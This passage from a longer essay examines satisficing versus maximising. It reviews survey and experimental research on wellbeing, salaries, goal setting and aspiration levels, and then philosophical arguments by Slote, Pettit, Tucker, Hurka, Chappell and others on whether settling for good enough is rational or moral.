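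The team gave the survey to 1,747 people in seven groups. Four were students, and the others were health workers at a seminar, travellers at a railway station and people waiting to hear whether they would serve on a jury. Five further statements measured how prone people were to regret, meaning the feeling, not the total shortfall that measured the florist's choices. Most groups also answered questions about happiness, and some about depression.

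The correlations below can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. The last column converts them into numbers of people, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Correlation with maximising | Of 100 people in the top half for maximising, how many are in the top half on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.52 | 67 |
| Depression | 0.34 | 61 |
| Happiness | −0.25 | 42 |

Maximisers are less happy on average, but plenty are happier than most satisficers. Proneness to regret accounted for much of the difference. When Schwartz and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation between maximising and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. They warned that a survey taken at one moment can't show what causes what.

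Later research has mostly found the same link with wellbeing. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, in *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, pooled 683 results from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people, to find out what strengthens or weakens the link. *Choosing to be happy?* used a large national sample and found that older adults were less likely to describe themselves as maximisers, and that this lower tendency to maximise was associated with better wellbeing two years later. The delay slightly weakens the argument that people maximise because they are unhappy, though someone who was unhappy at the second survey may well have been unhappy at the first.

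Showing that satisficers are happier does not answer the charge of mediocrity. A critic can reply that people who are content with a poor job have no reason to look for a better one. To answer this objection, researchers have to compare the results that maximisers and satisficers get.

### Graduates who earned more and felt worse

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, by Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, followed final-year students at eleven American colleges and universities as they looked for work. In November 2001, when they were starting their search, 548 students answered eleven of the survey's statements, this time on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers questioned them again in February, when many were having interviews, and in May, when they were accepting offers.

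| | Upper half for maximising | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (out of 9) | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Negative feelings in November (out of 9) | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Negative feelings in May (out of 9) | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The maximisers' 20% higher salaries are the best-known evidence that satisficers settle for less, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many students dropped out of the study or had not accepted a job by May, so the salary analysis covers only about 120 graduates. Maximisers were also more likely to be men and to attend highly ranked universities, and both groups earned more. After allowing for sex, university rank, age, subject and grades, Iyengar and colleagues found that each extra point on the maximising scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. Based on the spread of scores implied by the paper's other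 results, the two halves of the sample probably differed by about 1.7 points, which makes the adjusted gap roughly $4,400, or 12%.

At the less highly ranked universities, the typical maximiser planned to apply for twenty jobs and the typical satisficer for ten, but maximisers did not get significantly more interviews or offers, so their higher pay did not come from having more offers. Part of the difference in pay was associated with using outside help and information, such as careers services, company rankings, advice from family and comparisons with other students. A satisficer could use all of these to decide what salary to insist on.

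Maximisers were less satisfied than satisficers even when their pay was the same. They more often fantasised about jobs they weren't pursuing and wished they had explored more options, which together statistically accounted for about half of the gap in satisfaction. But they had felt worse since November, before they could have compared many offers, so their general mood may explain some of the gap. The study also recorded pay but not working conditions, and it ended before the graduates started work. Maximisers who were anxious in May might have been enjoying their jobs by Christmas, or might have found that the higher salary came with a bad boss.

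They also didn't ask students for the lowest salary they would accept. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the better-paid graduates had higher thresholds, searched longer after meeting them, or had some other advantage that employers noticed.

### Bounced cheques and nights in jail

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007), in *Maximizers versus satisficers*, found the opposite pattern in a more varied group. They recruited 360 people around Pittsburgh, nearly half of them through social service organisations in poorer areas. Participants were aged 18 to 88, and most were women. They answered the original thirteen statements and reported which of 41 bad things had happened to them, such as ruining clothes in the wash, bouncing a cheque, losing a home to foreclosure or spending a night in jail. Rarer events counted for more. For most events, people got credit for avoiding them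 only if they had been in a position to experience them, so someone who had never had a driving licence got no credit for not losing one.

Parker and colleagues found that maximisers reported worse outcomes, with a correlation of −0.26. The correlation shrank to a weak −0.13 after they allowed for age, sex, education, a rough measure of social position, other decision-making habits and skill at standard decision problems. They also point out that people may start trying harder to find the best option because earlier choices went badly.

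The Pittsburgh results are consistent with the salary study, because avoiding bad outcomes is different from getting excellent ones. A lawyer can earn a high salary and still lock herself out of her house. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, cite work by the psychologist Evan Polman suggesting that maximisers get more of both good and bad outcomes. If one application in ten succeeds, a graduate who sends twenty can expect two offers and eighteen rejections, while one who sends ten can expect one offer and nine rejections. Whether the first graduate looks better off depends on whether we count offers or rejections. But this can't fully explain the higher salaries, because the maximisers in the salary study did not get significantly more offers.

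The two studies may also have picked out different sorts of people. Maximisers were more common at top universities in one, and among people with less education in the other. The Pittsburgh maximisers were very unlike the optimiser of economic theory, who compares every option. They were no more likely than others to say they decided rationally, by weighing options systematically, but more likely to say they put decisions off (a correlation of 0.37) and made them on the spur of the moment (0.31). Parker and colleagues suggest that people who keep postponing a choice may have to make it in a rush.

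### High standards and long searches

The survey measures at least three things at once: high standards, searching through alternatives, and difficulty making decisions. Someone can have any one of these without the others, which helps explain why the people it identifies are so different.

Suppose Ruth strongly agrees that she has the highest standards and never settles for second best, so she rates those two statements 7. She doesn't flick through channels or agonise over letters, so she rates the other eleven statements 2. Her average is about 2.8, well below the typical score of 3.9, so researchers would call her a satisficer. Her brother Tom doesn't care much about standards and rates those two statements 2, but he is restless and indecisive and rates the rest 5. He averages about 4.5, which makes him a maximiser. If Ruth is happier than Tom, that isn't evidence that low standards make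 people happy.

In the original data, the two statements about standards had the weakest links with the rest of the survey. Schwartz and colleagues also measured personal perfectionism separately among the railway travellers. Maximisers tended to have lower self-esteem (a correlation of −0.30), but perfectionists did not, and if anything they were slightly happier than other people.

Cheek and Schwartz reviewed the eleven measures of maximising that psychologists had published by 2016. In the largest analysis they describe, Nenkov and colleagues (2008) used answers from more than 5,000 people to examine the three parts of the original survey separately.

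| Part of the survey | Feelings of regret | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| High standards | more | no link with happiness, life satisfaction or depression |
| Searching through alternatives | more | lower life satisfaction |
| Difficulty deciding | more | lower life satisfaction, more depression |

Other scales give similar results. Scores on one that mainly measures wanting the best have no link with life satisfaction, and people who score high on another are more optimistic. People who want the best tend to feel more regret, but unhappiness is more strongly linked to long searches and difficult decisions than to wanting the best.

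Psychologists disagree about which of these parts belong to maximising. Dalal and colleagues argued in 2015 that maximisers are people who refuse to lower their standards, and that standards are the only thing that separates them from satisficers. Turner and colleagues left high standards out of their measure altogether. Cheek and Schwartz define maximising as the goal of choosing the best, pursued by searching through and comparing alternatives, and they treat regret and difficulty deciding as possible causes or results. On their view, a maximiser and a satisficer can have identical standards. The satisficer stops when an option meets them, and the maximiser may keep looking. (Schwartz is defending a concept that he helped to introduce, but this part of his argument follows Simon closely.)

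An example shows why the difference matters. Several graduates each get job offers of $36,000, $41,000, $46,000, $44,000 and $48,000, in that order, and the employers keep the offers open.

| Graduate | Lowest salary she will accept | When she stops | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $35,000 | at the first acceptable offer | $36,000 |
| Beth | $45,000 | at the first acceptable offer | $46,000 |
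| Cleo | $35,000 | after all five offers | $48,000 |

Ana and Beth are both satisficers, but Beth earns $10,000 more, a bigger gap than between the two halves of the student sample. Cleo, the only maximiser, earns $2,000 more than Beth. If the fifth offer arrives two months after the third, Beth will have earned about $7,700 before Cleo starts work, and Cleo will need nearly four years to catch up. A study that compared Ana and Beth's average salary with Cleo's would find that satisficing costs $7,000 a year, but most of that difference comes from Ana's low threshold.

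In 2015, Misuraca and colleagues distinguished satisficers from "minimisers", who, like Ana, look for the least that will do. Their survey includes a statement about stopping at the first option that works, which describes satisficing, and another about always setting targets that take minimal effort, which describes one kind of minimising. They wrote that minimisers "settle for mediocrity", the words Barry Schwartz had rejected as a description of satisficers. By this distinction, the charge of mediocrity is fair to Ana but not to Beth, although both follow Simon's procedure.

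Surveys don't establish whether trying to find the best makes people feel worse. Ma and Roese tested this in 2014 by putting people into a "maximising mind-set", in which they compared options and aimed for the best. According to Cheek and Schwartz, these people felt more regret, were less satisfied and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the mind-set combined aiming for the best with comparing options, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of raising standards alone.

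### Hard goals

Researchers can separate the effect of ambition from that of personality by assigning goals at random. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, psychologists who spent decades studying goals of differing difficulty, reported in their 2002 review, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, that specific, difficult goals led to better performance than telling people to do their best. The effect sizes in the analyses they drew on ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, which means that the average person with a specific, difficult goal did better than about 66% to 79% of people told to do their best.

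People told to "do your best", which sounds like an instruction to optimise, perform worse than people given a specific, difficult goal. Locke and Latham attribute this to the lack of a definite standard. A typist who is told to do her best can count almost any speed as her best, whereas a target of seventy words a minute would show her when she was falling short. Aiming for the best, as the critic of satisficing recommends, may therefore make people too easily satisfied, which is his objection to satisficing.

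Hard goals help mainly by making people work harder and for longer. People must be committed to the goal and able to reach it, and the benefit is smaller in complex tasks. In a 1989 study of an air traffic control simulation, Kanfer and Ackerman found that setting a performance goal too early could interfere with learning. A beginner who keeps checking how many planes she has landed has less attention for learning how to land them.

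Critics of goal-setting also worry that a hard goal can encourage recklessness. Suppose a saleswoman needs $100 to reach her target for the day. She can take a certain $80, or a gamble with an even chance of $110 or nothing. Only the gamble can get her to $100, but it pays $55 on average. If she cares more about reaching the target than about the money, she will choose the gamble and earn less in the long run.

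### Aiming for $25 a round

*Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports experiments on a problem like the florist's, in which people have to try options repeatedly to learn what they are worth. Each participant played a manager choosing among three product platforms over fifty rounds. The platforms paid an average of $25, $20 and $15 in virtual money, but any single payment could be up to $10 higher or lower, and participants did not know the averages.

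The experimenters told one group that the previous manager had earned $25 a round and the other that he had earned $20, and asked both groups to beat him. A person who picked platforms at random would average $20, while averaging $25 would normally require choosing the best platform from the first round on.

| | Target of $25 a round | Target of $20 a round |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds on the best platform | 29.1 | 26.3 |
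| Rounds on the worst platform | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Total earnings | $1,109 | $1,083 |

Many theories of organisations predict that a higher target makes people explore more, because they fall short more often. In this experiment, people with the higher target explored less, and when they left the best platform they were less likely to try the worst one. They also earned more, though only by about 2%. Even random choice would earn about $1,000, so it is fairer to compare what each group earned above that. The high-target group got 43% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the other group got 33%.

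On average, participants with the high target finished about $140 below it, while those with the moderate target beat theirs by $83. Someone who judged the groups by whether they met their own thresholds would rank the moderate-target group higher, even though it earned less.

The paper attributes the result to how a threshold sorts experience into successes and failures. With a threshold of $25, the worst platform succeeds only about 5% of the time, so a few tries are enough to put people off it. With a threshold of $20, the worst platform succeeds about 30% of the time and the best about 80%, so an unlucky run can more easily lead people to confuse the two.

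A simpler example in the paper has two options. One pays between $0.50 and $1.50 and the other between nothing and $1, with every amount in each range equally likely. Suppose a chooser tries each option the same number of times, counts how often it meets her threshold and picks the one with more successes, guessing if they tie. Her chance of picking the worse option is as follows.

| Tries of each option | Threshold of $0.50 | Threshold of $0.75 | Threshold of $1 |
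|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% | 3% |

The $1 threshold does better than the $0.75 one, as the paper argues. But a $0.50 threshold does exactly as well as $1, because the better option always meets it and the worse one meets it only half the time. A threshold helps her learn when it separates good options from bad ones, and a higher threshold doesn't always do that better. At $2, both options would fail every time, so she couldn't learn which was better.

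Another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that the high target worked partly as a hint. A participant who hears that the last manager averaged $25 learns that $25 is possible, while one who hears $20 may think that the $20 platform is as good as any. The florist's threshold of 80% likewise contained information that she couldn't have had at the start. Experimenters could check this by telling both groups what the previous manager earned and then giving them different targets.

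### When the best option changes

In a second experiment, the platforms changed without warning after thirty rounds. The worst platform became the best, averaging $25, and the other two each fell by $5.

| | Target of $25 a round | Target of $20 a round |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the first 30 rounds | $652 | $634 |
| Earnings in the last 20 rounds | $406 | $416 |
| Total | $1,058 | $1,050 |

People with the high target were slower to adapt. They chose the new best platform in 5 of the last 20 rounds, compared with 7.5 for the others, because they had learned early to avoid it. Even so, their better start kept them slightly ahead overall. Another version of the experiment ran for fifty rounds after the change, and in the last twenty, people with the high target again chose the best platform more often than the others.

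The experimenters also tried raising the worst platform's payoff from $15 to $30 a round while leaving the others at $25 and $20. Participants with the high target used the improved platform in only about 3 of the remaining 20 rounds. Their favourite platform still paid as much as they had been told to aim for, so they had little reason to try the others. Their target had been as high as anyone could reasonably set it, but it was now too low, and they usually missed the extra $5 a round.

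Firms also don't always search harder when their results fall below their aspirations. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* cites a 2018 review by Posen and colleagues, in which only a little over half of the studies found that they did. The rest found no clear effect or the opposite.

### Savings goals in the Philippines

Missing a target may matter more when people's own money is involved than in a fifty-round game. In *Aspirations and Financial Decisions*, McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang (2022) encouraged a randomly chosen group of poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines to raise their financial aspirations. These entrepreneurs set more ambitious savings goals than the others, but nearly all of them fell far short.

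Two years later they had saved no more than the comparison group. They had also borrowed less and invested less in their businesses, and they felt less in control of their lives. The researchers conclude that aspirations set too high can frustrate people, which makes them invest less.

This result complicates the advice to start high and adjust. Simulated choosers who start with an unattainable threshold keep trying options until the threshold comes down, without getting discouraged. But a shopkeeper who has promised herself to save a large sum and has almost nothing after six months may decide that saving isn't for people like her. If she had aimed to save a little each week, she might have learned that she could do it and then raised the amount. Starting high is safer when failure does little harm, as when a car dealer can cut the price of a car that hasn't sold.

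### A target is not a minimum

Most of these experiments changed what people were aiming for, but a satisficer's threshold also determines what she will refuse. The participants who aimed for $25 a round could not refuse a payment of $18, and the entrepreneurs kept whatever they had saved. So the experiments show that a higher target can improve results, and sometimes harm them, but they don't show what happens when people raise the minimum they will accept.

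The same figure can have very different effects as a target and as a minimum. The house seller whose offers ranged from $200,000 to $300,000 did best with a minimum of $280,000. Suppose he also has a target of $295,000. When a buyer offers $284,000, he says he was hoping for $295,000, so the buyer goes up to $288,000 and he sells, gaining $4,000. If $295,000 were his minimum, he would have to refuse the $288,000 and keep looking. In the original example, where buyers did not bargain, raising the minimum that far cost much more in extra searching than it added to the price.

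In *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations* (2002), Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec compared negotiators who focused on their target, the ideal price they could hope for, with negotiators who focused on the worst price they would accept. Those who focused on the target got better deals but were less satisfied with them. This resembles the pattern among the job-hunting graduates, with the advantage that the experimenters controlled what people focused on.

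The result supports part of the critic's case. A seller who thinks only about his minimum may accept $284,000 without asking for more, because the offer meets that minimum. Simon's seller didn't have this problem, because his buyers named a price that he could only accept or refuse. When the other side can improve an offer, a satisficer needs a target as well as a minimum.

The lower satisfaction was also avoidable. In their last experiment, Galinsky and his colleagues reminded negotiators of their minimum after the deal, and those who had focused on their target became more satisfied with what they got. The house seller can likewise keep his $295,000 target in mind while negotiating, then compare the $288,000 sale price with his $280,000 minimum after signing.

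## Is it reasonable to stop at good enough when something better is free?

Suppose two buyers make the house seller firm offers at the same time, one of $284,000 and the other of $288,000. Both exceed his minimum of $280,000, and he cares only about price. Search costs, missing information or lack of time can't justify taking $284,000, and raising his minimum to $283,000 wouldn't rule out the lower offer.

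Simon would have told him to take the $288,000. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes a 1959 article in which Simon wrote that a firm with several options at or above its threshold "will choose the best of those known to be available". For Simon, then, satisficing was a way to decide when to stop looking. Slote went further, arguing that a rational person may knowingly turn down what is better for himself because he already has enough.

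### The seller, the snack and the wish

Slote starts with a man who is moving to another town and asks a good price for his house, though he might get more. He asks no more because his wants are moderate and the price satisfies them, not because he fears the house won't sell or is too rich to care about extra money. But this man only fails to seek a better price, so Slote changes the story. An agent receives a firm bid and tells the buyer, who is in no hurry, that the seller may be out of town for three or four days. The seller is actually at home and hears about the bid that day. He could wait a few days, at no risk, to see whether someone offers more, but he tells the agent to accept at once.

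Suppose the bid is $80,000 and there is a one-in-four chance that someone will offer $90,000 before the buyer expects an answer. Waiting is worth $2,500 on average and costs nothing, so under the stopping condition for a house sale, the seller should wait. Slote thinks the seller may reasonably accept the $80,000.

In his best-known example, an office worker has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. His employer keeps a refrigerator of free snacks beside his desk, and he knows he would enjoy one. He leaves them alone because he is fine as he is, not because he is dieting, busy or saving his appetite for dinner. Most people do this sort of thing, and hardly anyone thinks it irrational.

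Perhaps a snack the worker doesn't want isn't good for him, so he gives up nothing by declining it. Slote replies that what a person wants can differ from what is good for him. Otherwise nobody could sacrifice himself, because a man who died for others would be pursuing his own good by doing what he most wanted. But Slote grants that a snack is such a small benefit that it's hard to tell whether the worker has lost anything, so he turns to the fairy-tale hero who has a single wish and asks for enough money to keep his family in comfort. The hero knows he would be better off with more. Fairy tales contain many lessons about human folly, yet they don't usually present this wish as foolish.

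If the hero can wish for any sum, there is always a larger one, so no wish is the best and he has to stop somewhere. Tucker lists such cases among the standard justifications for choosing less than one could have had. In a cleaner test, a genie holds out two bags of gold, one with enough for a comfortable life and one with ten times as much, and promises that neither will bring any harm. Someone who excused the modest wish may well wonder why the hero would leave the larger bag.

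Slote doesn't extend his defence of satisficing to a choice between two firm house offers. The philosophers Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover had suggested that, on his view, a moderate seller might take a firm $80,000 over a firm $90,000. Slote answers that this certainly doesn't follow. Striving for a higher price can look like "grubbing", but a seller who already has the higher offer doesn't have to grub for it, and he can't be sure he will never need the extra $10,000. So the best-known philosophical defence of satisficing doesn't support the seller who takes $284,000.

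### Pettit asks for a reason

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied to an earlier paper of Slote's in 1984. As Slote reports the objection, Pettit accepts that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good enough. But great wealth is good enough too, so in Pettit's view the hero has no reason to choose moderate wealth *in preference to* great wealth, and his choice is irrational. Moe, the seller with five open offers in *We Are Optimizers*, had the same difficulty.

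Slote gives two answers. The first is that people often choose between options without a reason to prefer either. Buridan's ass, in the old philosophical example, starves between two equal piles of hay because it can't find such a reason. Slote recalls reading that Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, once spent twenty minutes trying to decide whether to go up to a party by the left staircase or the right. Either choice would have been rational. But Balfour's choice differs from the hero's because the staircases were equally good, while one of the hero's two bags of gold is better than the other. If the left staircase had been twice as long, Balfour would have had a reason to take the right one.

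The other, stronger answer is that a moderate person may refuse something because it is much more than she needs. To show that this is a real reason, Slote describes someone who can have one or two free copies of the morning paper. There are plenty for everyone and a second copy is no trouble to carry, but she takes one because she doesn't need two.

A critic could let lack of need break ties but deny that it can outweigh any gain in well-being. Slote finds this position unstable and compares it with that of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who let equality decide only between acts that produce the same total happiness. Slote argues that if equality matters at all, it should matter more than that, and he thinks the same of need. This doesn't follow in every case. A referee can toss a coin to separate two level teams without thinking that the coin should ever count against a goal.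 Slote has to show that lack of need is more like equality than like the coin, but he relies on the examples of the snack and the wish, which are themselves in dispute.

He finds a second reason in his examples, that the person's present state is already satisfactory. A hotel guest is reading a free newspaper when a nervous new employee offers to exchange it for another copy. The guest politely keeps the one he has. He does need a newspaper, and the other copy is just as good, so only his satisfaction with things as they are explains his refusal. This reason may apply to the office worker, who is content before anyone mentions snacks. It doesn't apply to the hero with two bags, because keeping things as they are would mean taking neither.

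Slote's defence is also hard to combine with the reply that a satisficer's threshold can be very high. He accepts the philosopher Peter Railton's point that someone willing to stop only at a very high level of satisfaction isn't moderate in her desires. The stamp collector who buys only flawless stamps therefore can't use moderation to justify ignoring a rarer one at the same price in the next tray.

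### Mary and Suzy

Tucker distinguishes these cases with two characters. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but she sometimes takes less because the better option would sacrifice something else she cares about, for example by violating someone's rights. Suzy takes the lesser option because it is good enough, which is all she really wants. Tucker calls Suzy's way of choosing "radical" satisficing and Mary's "motivated submaximization", the category in which he placed Narveson's defence of living on a budget. To rule out ignorance as an excuse, he considers only people who know all their options and how those options rank.

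One way to tell Mary's kind of choice from Suzy's is to ask what the person would do without a reason to refuse the better option. Suppose a seller takes $284,000 from a young family and refuses $288,000 from a developer who would knock the house down. He chose as Mary does if he would have taken the higher offer from a second family, and as Suzy does if he would still have been content with $284,000 only because it was enough.

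Most everyday defences of "good enough" are like Mary's. A nurse declines a better-paid post because the shifts would keep her from her children. A guest refuses a free dessert because he wants to sleep well, and a landlord lets a flat below the market rent to a tenant he trusts. Taking the better option would have meant giving up something else they valued, so it wasn't free. Besides the lack of any best option, Tucker lists three widely accepted justifications for taking less: a special tie to particular people, a conflict between goods that have no common measure, and a moral limit on how one may pursue the good. In all these cases, a person can want as much as possible and still have a reason to accept less.

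Tucker argues that the snack and house-sale examples don't settle whether Suzy's way of choosing is reasonable, because Mary could make the same choices. He adds that Slote's moderate person is a Mary. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Slote wrote that the moderate person always has some reason to choose the best and does so when other things are equal. Her not needing the best counts against choosing it and can outweigh that reason. Tucker corrects his earlier reading of Slote as a defender of radical satisficing. He finds only two possible exceptions to the pattern among the published defences of satisficing.

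How to classify Slote's view depends on what "I don't need it" means. If the hero doesn't need the larger bag because he would be comfortable with the smaller one, he seems to be giving Suzy's reason in different words. Slote can call it a separate reason only if lack of need matters apart from how well off a person is, and his main evidence for that is the case of the woman who takes one newspaper.

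### Serving a wider optimum

The philosopher Michael Byron thinks satisficing is defensible only as a means to optimising some other good. According to Tucker, Byron defined satisficing in a 1998 article as choosing means to one's end that are good enough but not the best. Byron considers this incoherent when no other good is at stake, because the person frustrates an end she has set herself.

Suppose a pianist has a practice room all day and stops working on a difficult passage once she can play it cleanly, although another ten minutes would improve it. If she stops to rest her hands for the evening's concert, she is giving up some polish on that passage so that she performs better overall. But if her only aim is to play that passage as well as she can, and she gains nothing by stopping, her decision is hard to make sense of.

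Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan argued in 1986, as Tucker reports, that someone might aim at the good enough for its own sake as a way of getting the most good overall. For example, a woman who used to agonise over small choices trains herself to take the first decent seat on the train. One morning she notices a better one across the aisle and stays where she is. Moving would have no downside that day, but she would soon lose the habit if she reconsidered her seat every morning, and the habit has made her happier. Tucker doesn't count her as a radical satisficer, since the habit is a means to the best life she can have. If she could move without starting to fret again, the benefits of the habit would give her no reason to stay.

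Byron's argument succeeds against anyone whose goal is to have as much as possible. Tucker's defence of Suzy starts from the fact that she doesn't have this goal.

### Can "good enough" be the whole reason?

Tucker sympathises with Suzy but admits that nobody has yet given a good argument for choosing as she does. He tries to show that the three main objections to her choice also fail.

One objection to stopping at good enough starts from the premise that when one option is good enough and another is better, there is some reason to choose the better one. It adds that a person may go against a reason to choose one option over another only if something counts against that reason. Nothing does in Suzy's case, so by this argument she chooses badly.

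Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He points out that a reason can *justify* a choice, making it appropriate if nothing counts against it, and can also *require* a choice, making it inappropriate to do anything else unless something counts against that choice. The great pain of an operation requires a patient to refuse it unless, say, it would save her life. The pleasure of a snack might justify eating the snack without requiring it. Tucker suggests that a satisficer should think of all improvements above the threshold as justifying a choice without requiring it. Suppose 50 units of well-being count as good enough. Someone who can have 40 or 60 must take the 60, other things being equal, while someone who can have 60 or 100 may take either.

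Tucker is right that critics have mostly assumed the second premise. Even the philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose defence of it Tucker calls the most impressive in this debate, offers little more than the remark that the alternative is "hard to imagine". The premise practically amounts to saying that Suzy is wrong, so critics can't use it against her without further argument. But Tucker doesn't argue for the rule about 50 units either, and that rule practically amounts to saying that she is right. The rule is also strange at the threshold, because it makes a rise from 49 to 50 compulsory but leaves a rise from 50 to 100 optional, though that rise is fifty times as large. A defender could weaken the requirement gradually as a person becomes better off, but then no single figure would mark when she has enough.

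The second objection comes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who wrote of such choices that "there is just no reason not to do what is best". Tucker answers with the example of a woman who can have a life containing 9,000,001 units of well-being but picks one containing 9,000,000. The nine million units are an excellent reason for her choice, and any reason to take one option is also a reason not to take the others. The larger option contains those nine million units too, so they support it equally well. But Tucker thinks one reason can support two rival options, as when someone can give 50 units of benefit to either Joe or Jack.

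This shows that she had *a* reason for what she did, but it doesn't explain to Pettit why she took the smaller option rather than the larger. Both options include the nine million units, and the only difference, the extra unit, favours the option she refused. Joe and Jack, by contrast, would each have gained 50, so nothing favoured either. Tucker describes the satisficer's reason as one that grants freedom, because it makes more than one option worth choosing. If he is right, Suzy can say that she was free to take less, though she still can't say what made less preferable. That freedom is easier to grant to Suzy, since nobody would miss one unit in nine million, than to someone who takes 60 when she could have had 100.

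The third objection is Byron's charge of incoherence, and Tucker's answer to it is his most convincing. If Suzy's ultimate aim is to have *at least* nine million units, choosing the smaller option achieves it and frustrates none of her aims. But a critic can then ask whether that aim is sensible. A runner may want to finish a marathon in under four hours and not care whether her time is 3:58 or 3:50. Suzy's units, however, measure how well her life goes for her, and it is harder to see why she would stop caring about that at a particular number.

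Tucker calls the result a kind of stalemate. He shows that Suzy's position is coherent and that the usual arguments don't refute it, but he gives no reason to adopt it.

### A fixed level or a share of the best

How much Suzy gives up depends on her options and on whether her threshold is, in Hurka's terms, absolute (a fixed level) or comparative (close to the best available). Suppose she has three options worth 40, 60 and 100. With an absolute threshold of 50, she can take the 60 or the 100. With a comparative threshold of 90% of the best, she needs at least 90, so she must take the 100.

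| Options | Acceptable with an absolute threshold of 50 | Acceptable with a comparative threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 100 | 60 or 100 | 100 |
| 40, 60, 64 | 60 or 64 | 60 or 64 |
| 40, 42, 45 | 45 | 42 or 45 |

In the last row, no option reaches the absolute threshold. On Hurka's account, a person who can't reach it must do everything she can to improve matters, so she has to take the 45. The comparative threshold is more lenient here because it also allows the 42, which is within 10% of 45. An absolute threshold is therefore undemanding when the options are good and as strict as optimising when they are all bad.

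Hurka also describes the comparative threshold as a share of the largest possible *improvement*, which can give a different answer. If Suzy now has 40 and could have 100, the largest improvement is 60, and 90% of it would bring her to 94. An option worth 92 would then fail, although it is worth more than 90% of the best option. Anyone who promises to come "close to the best" should say which calculation she means.

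Only the absolute reading is open to the charge of mediocrity. It lets Suzy take 60 when she could have had 100, and it would still let her do so if someone added an option worth 1,000. Raising the threshold to 90 would keep her near the top only as long as nothing much better than 100 turned up. With a comparative threshold, she never loses more than a tenth of the best, so her result can't be mediocre compared with what was available. It can still be poor in itself. For example, 42 is a poor result if 50 is the least anyone could live on comfortably.

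A comparative threshold has its own weakness when the better option is free. To apply it, Suzy must know what the best option is worth, which the choir looking for a piano did not. If the best option is in front of her and free, she does know, but she could simply take it, so the threshold saves her no search or effort. And if her options are worth 92 and 100, it lets her give up 8 for nothing. Few people would call 92 mediocre, but losing 8 this way is as pointless as losing 40. So a critic can object to passed-up improvements even when someone's results are excellent.

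Hurka nevertheless prefers the absolute reading, at least for pleasure and contentment. He considers someone who could relieve all of another person's intense pain without giving anything up. A comparative threshold would let them stop after relieving a reasonable percentage of it, which he finds unacceptable. An absolute threshold fits his judgments better, since it gives a colleague no duty to fetch the contented office worker a snack but would require her to do something for him if he were miserable. Hurka claims only that morality doesn't demand that anyone make reasonably happy people ecstatic, not that happy people can't become happier.

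He finds it striking that all Slote's examples in support of satisficing concern values of this subjective kind. For knowledge and achievement, as with Bach's talents, he favours maximising, and he remarks that the Olympic motto isn't "Reasonably fast, reasonably high, reasonably strong". If he is right, a score of 60 may be perfectly acceptable for one person's enjoyment of an afternoon but mediocre for an orchestra that could have played at 100 with no more effort.

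### Preventing good for no reason

The stakes are higher when someone else bears the loss. Satisficing consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* explains Bradley's objection that a fixed threshold permits people to *prevent* good for no reason. Suppose a village will enjoy 100 units of well-being if a passer-by leaves a valve alone. He closes it, which benefits nobody and reduces the total to 60. If the threshold is 50, he has done nothing wrong. A threshold of 90% of the best available result would forbid this, but would still let him reduce the total to 92.

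Chappell replies with a view that removes the threshold for results and instead limits the effort that morality can demand to X units of willpower. An act is permissible if every alternative that would do more good takes more than X units and more willpower than the act itself. Suppose X is 5 and a woman has four ways to spend her Saturday.

| Act | Willpower needed | Good produced | Permissible? |
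|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 40 | no |
| Give money to a charity | 4 | 60 | yes |
| Volunteer at a well-staffed shelter | 9 | 80 | no |
| Volunteer at a shelter short of staff | 9 | 100 | yes |

She may stop at 60, because doing better would take more willpower than morality can demand of her. She must not stay at home, because giving money would do more good without exceeding that limit. The passer-by must not close the valve, because leaving it alone would do more good and take no willpower.

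Chappell measures the burden of an act by the willpower it takes, not by what the person loses. He imagines someone who sets up a large donation to charity while sleepwalking and wakes before the payment goes out. Letting the payment go ahead costs as much money as making the same donation from scratch, but it may take far less willpower. A person can therefore be obliged to allow the payment in cases where they wouldn't be obliged to start the donation themselves. Chappell sets the limit on how much willpower morality can demand by asking what a competent and informed person with adequate moral concern might do. The limit is higher for callous people, so they can't use their difficulty in caring as an excuse.

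In the table, the woman who volunteers at the well-staffed shelter does more good than the one who gives money, and puts in more than twice the effort, yet only the volunteer acts wrongly. Chappell wants this result, because otherwise people who exceeded the limit could waste good as freely as the passer-by does, but many people would think it harsh. The limit could also be too lenient. If a man in a rage would need more than X to stop himself from killing someone, the rule seems to permit the killing. Raising X for people who care too little about others solves the problem for a cruel man, but it is less clear that it does so for a decent man provoked past endurance.

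Chappell permits a worse result only when the better one would demand too much effort, which is the same kind of reason Mary has. He therefore doesn't defend settling for less when the better result takes no extra effort. He also thinks that people always have most reason to produce the best results and, in one sense of "ought", ought to do so. His threshold marks the point below which a person deserves blame.

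### What is still in dispute

Pettit is right that when two options are both good enough, that fact can't explain a preference for the worse one. Defenders of satisficing have mainly answered by giving another reason to choose the worse option, such as saving effort, loyalty, a useful habit or the wish not to have more than one needs. A person with such a reason can choose it without making a mistake.

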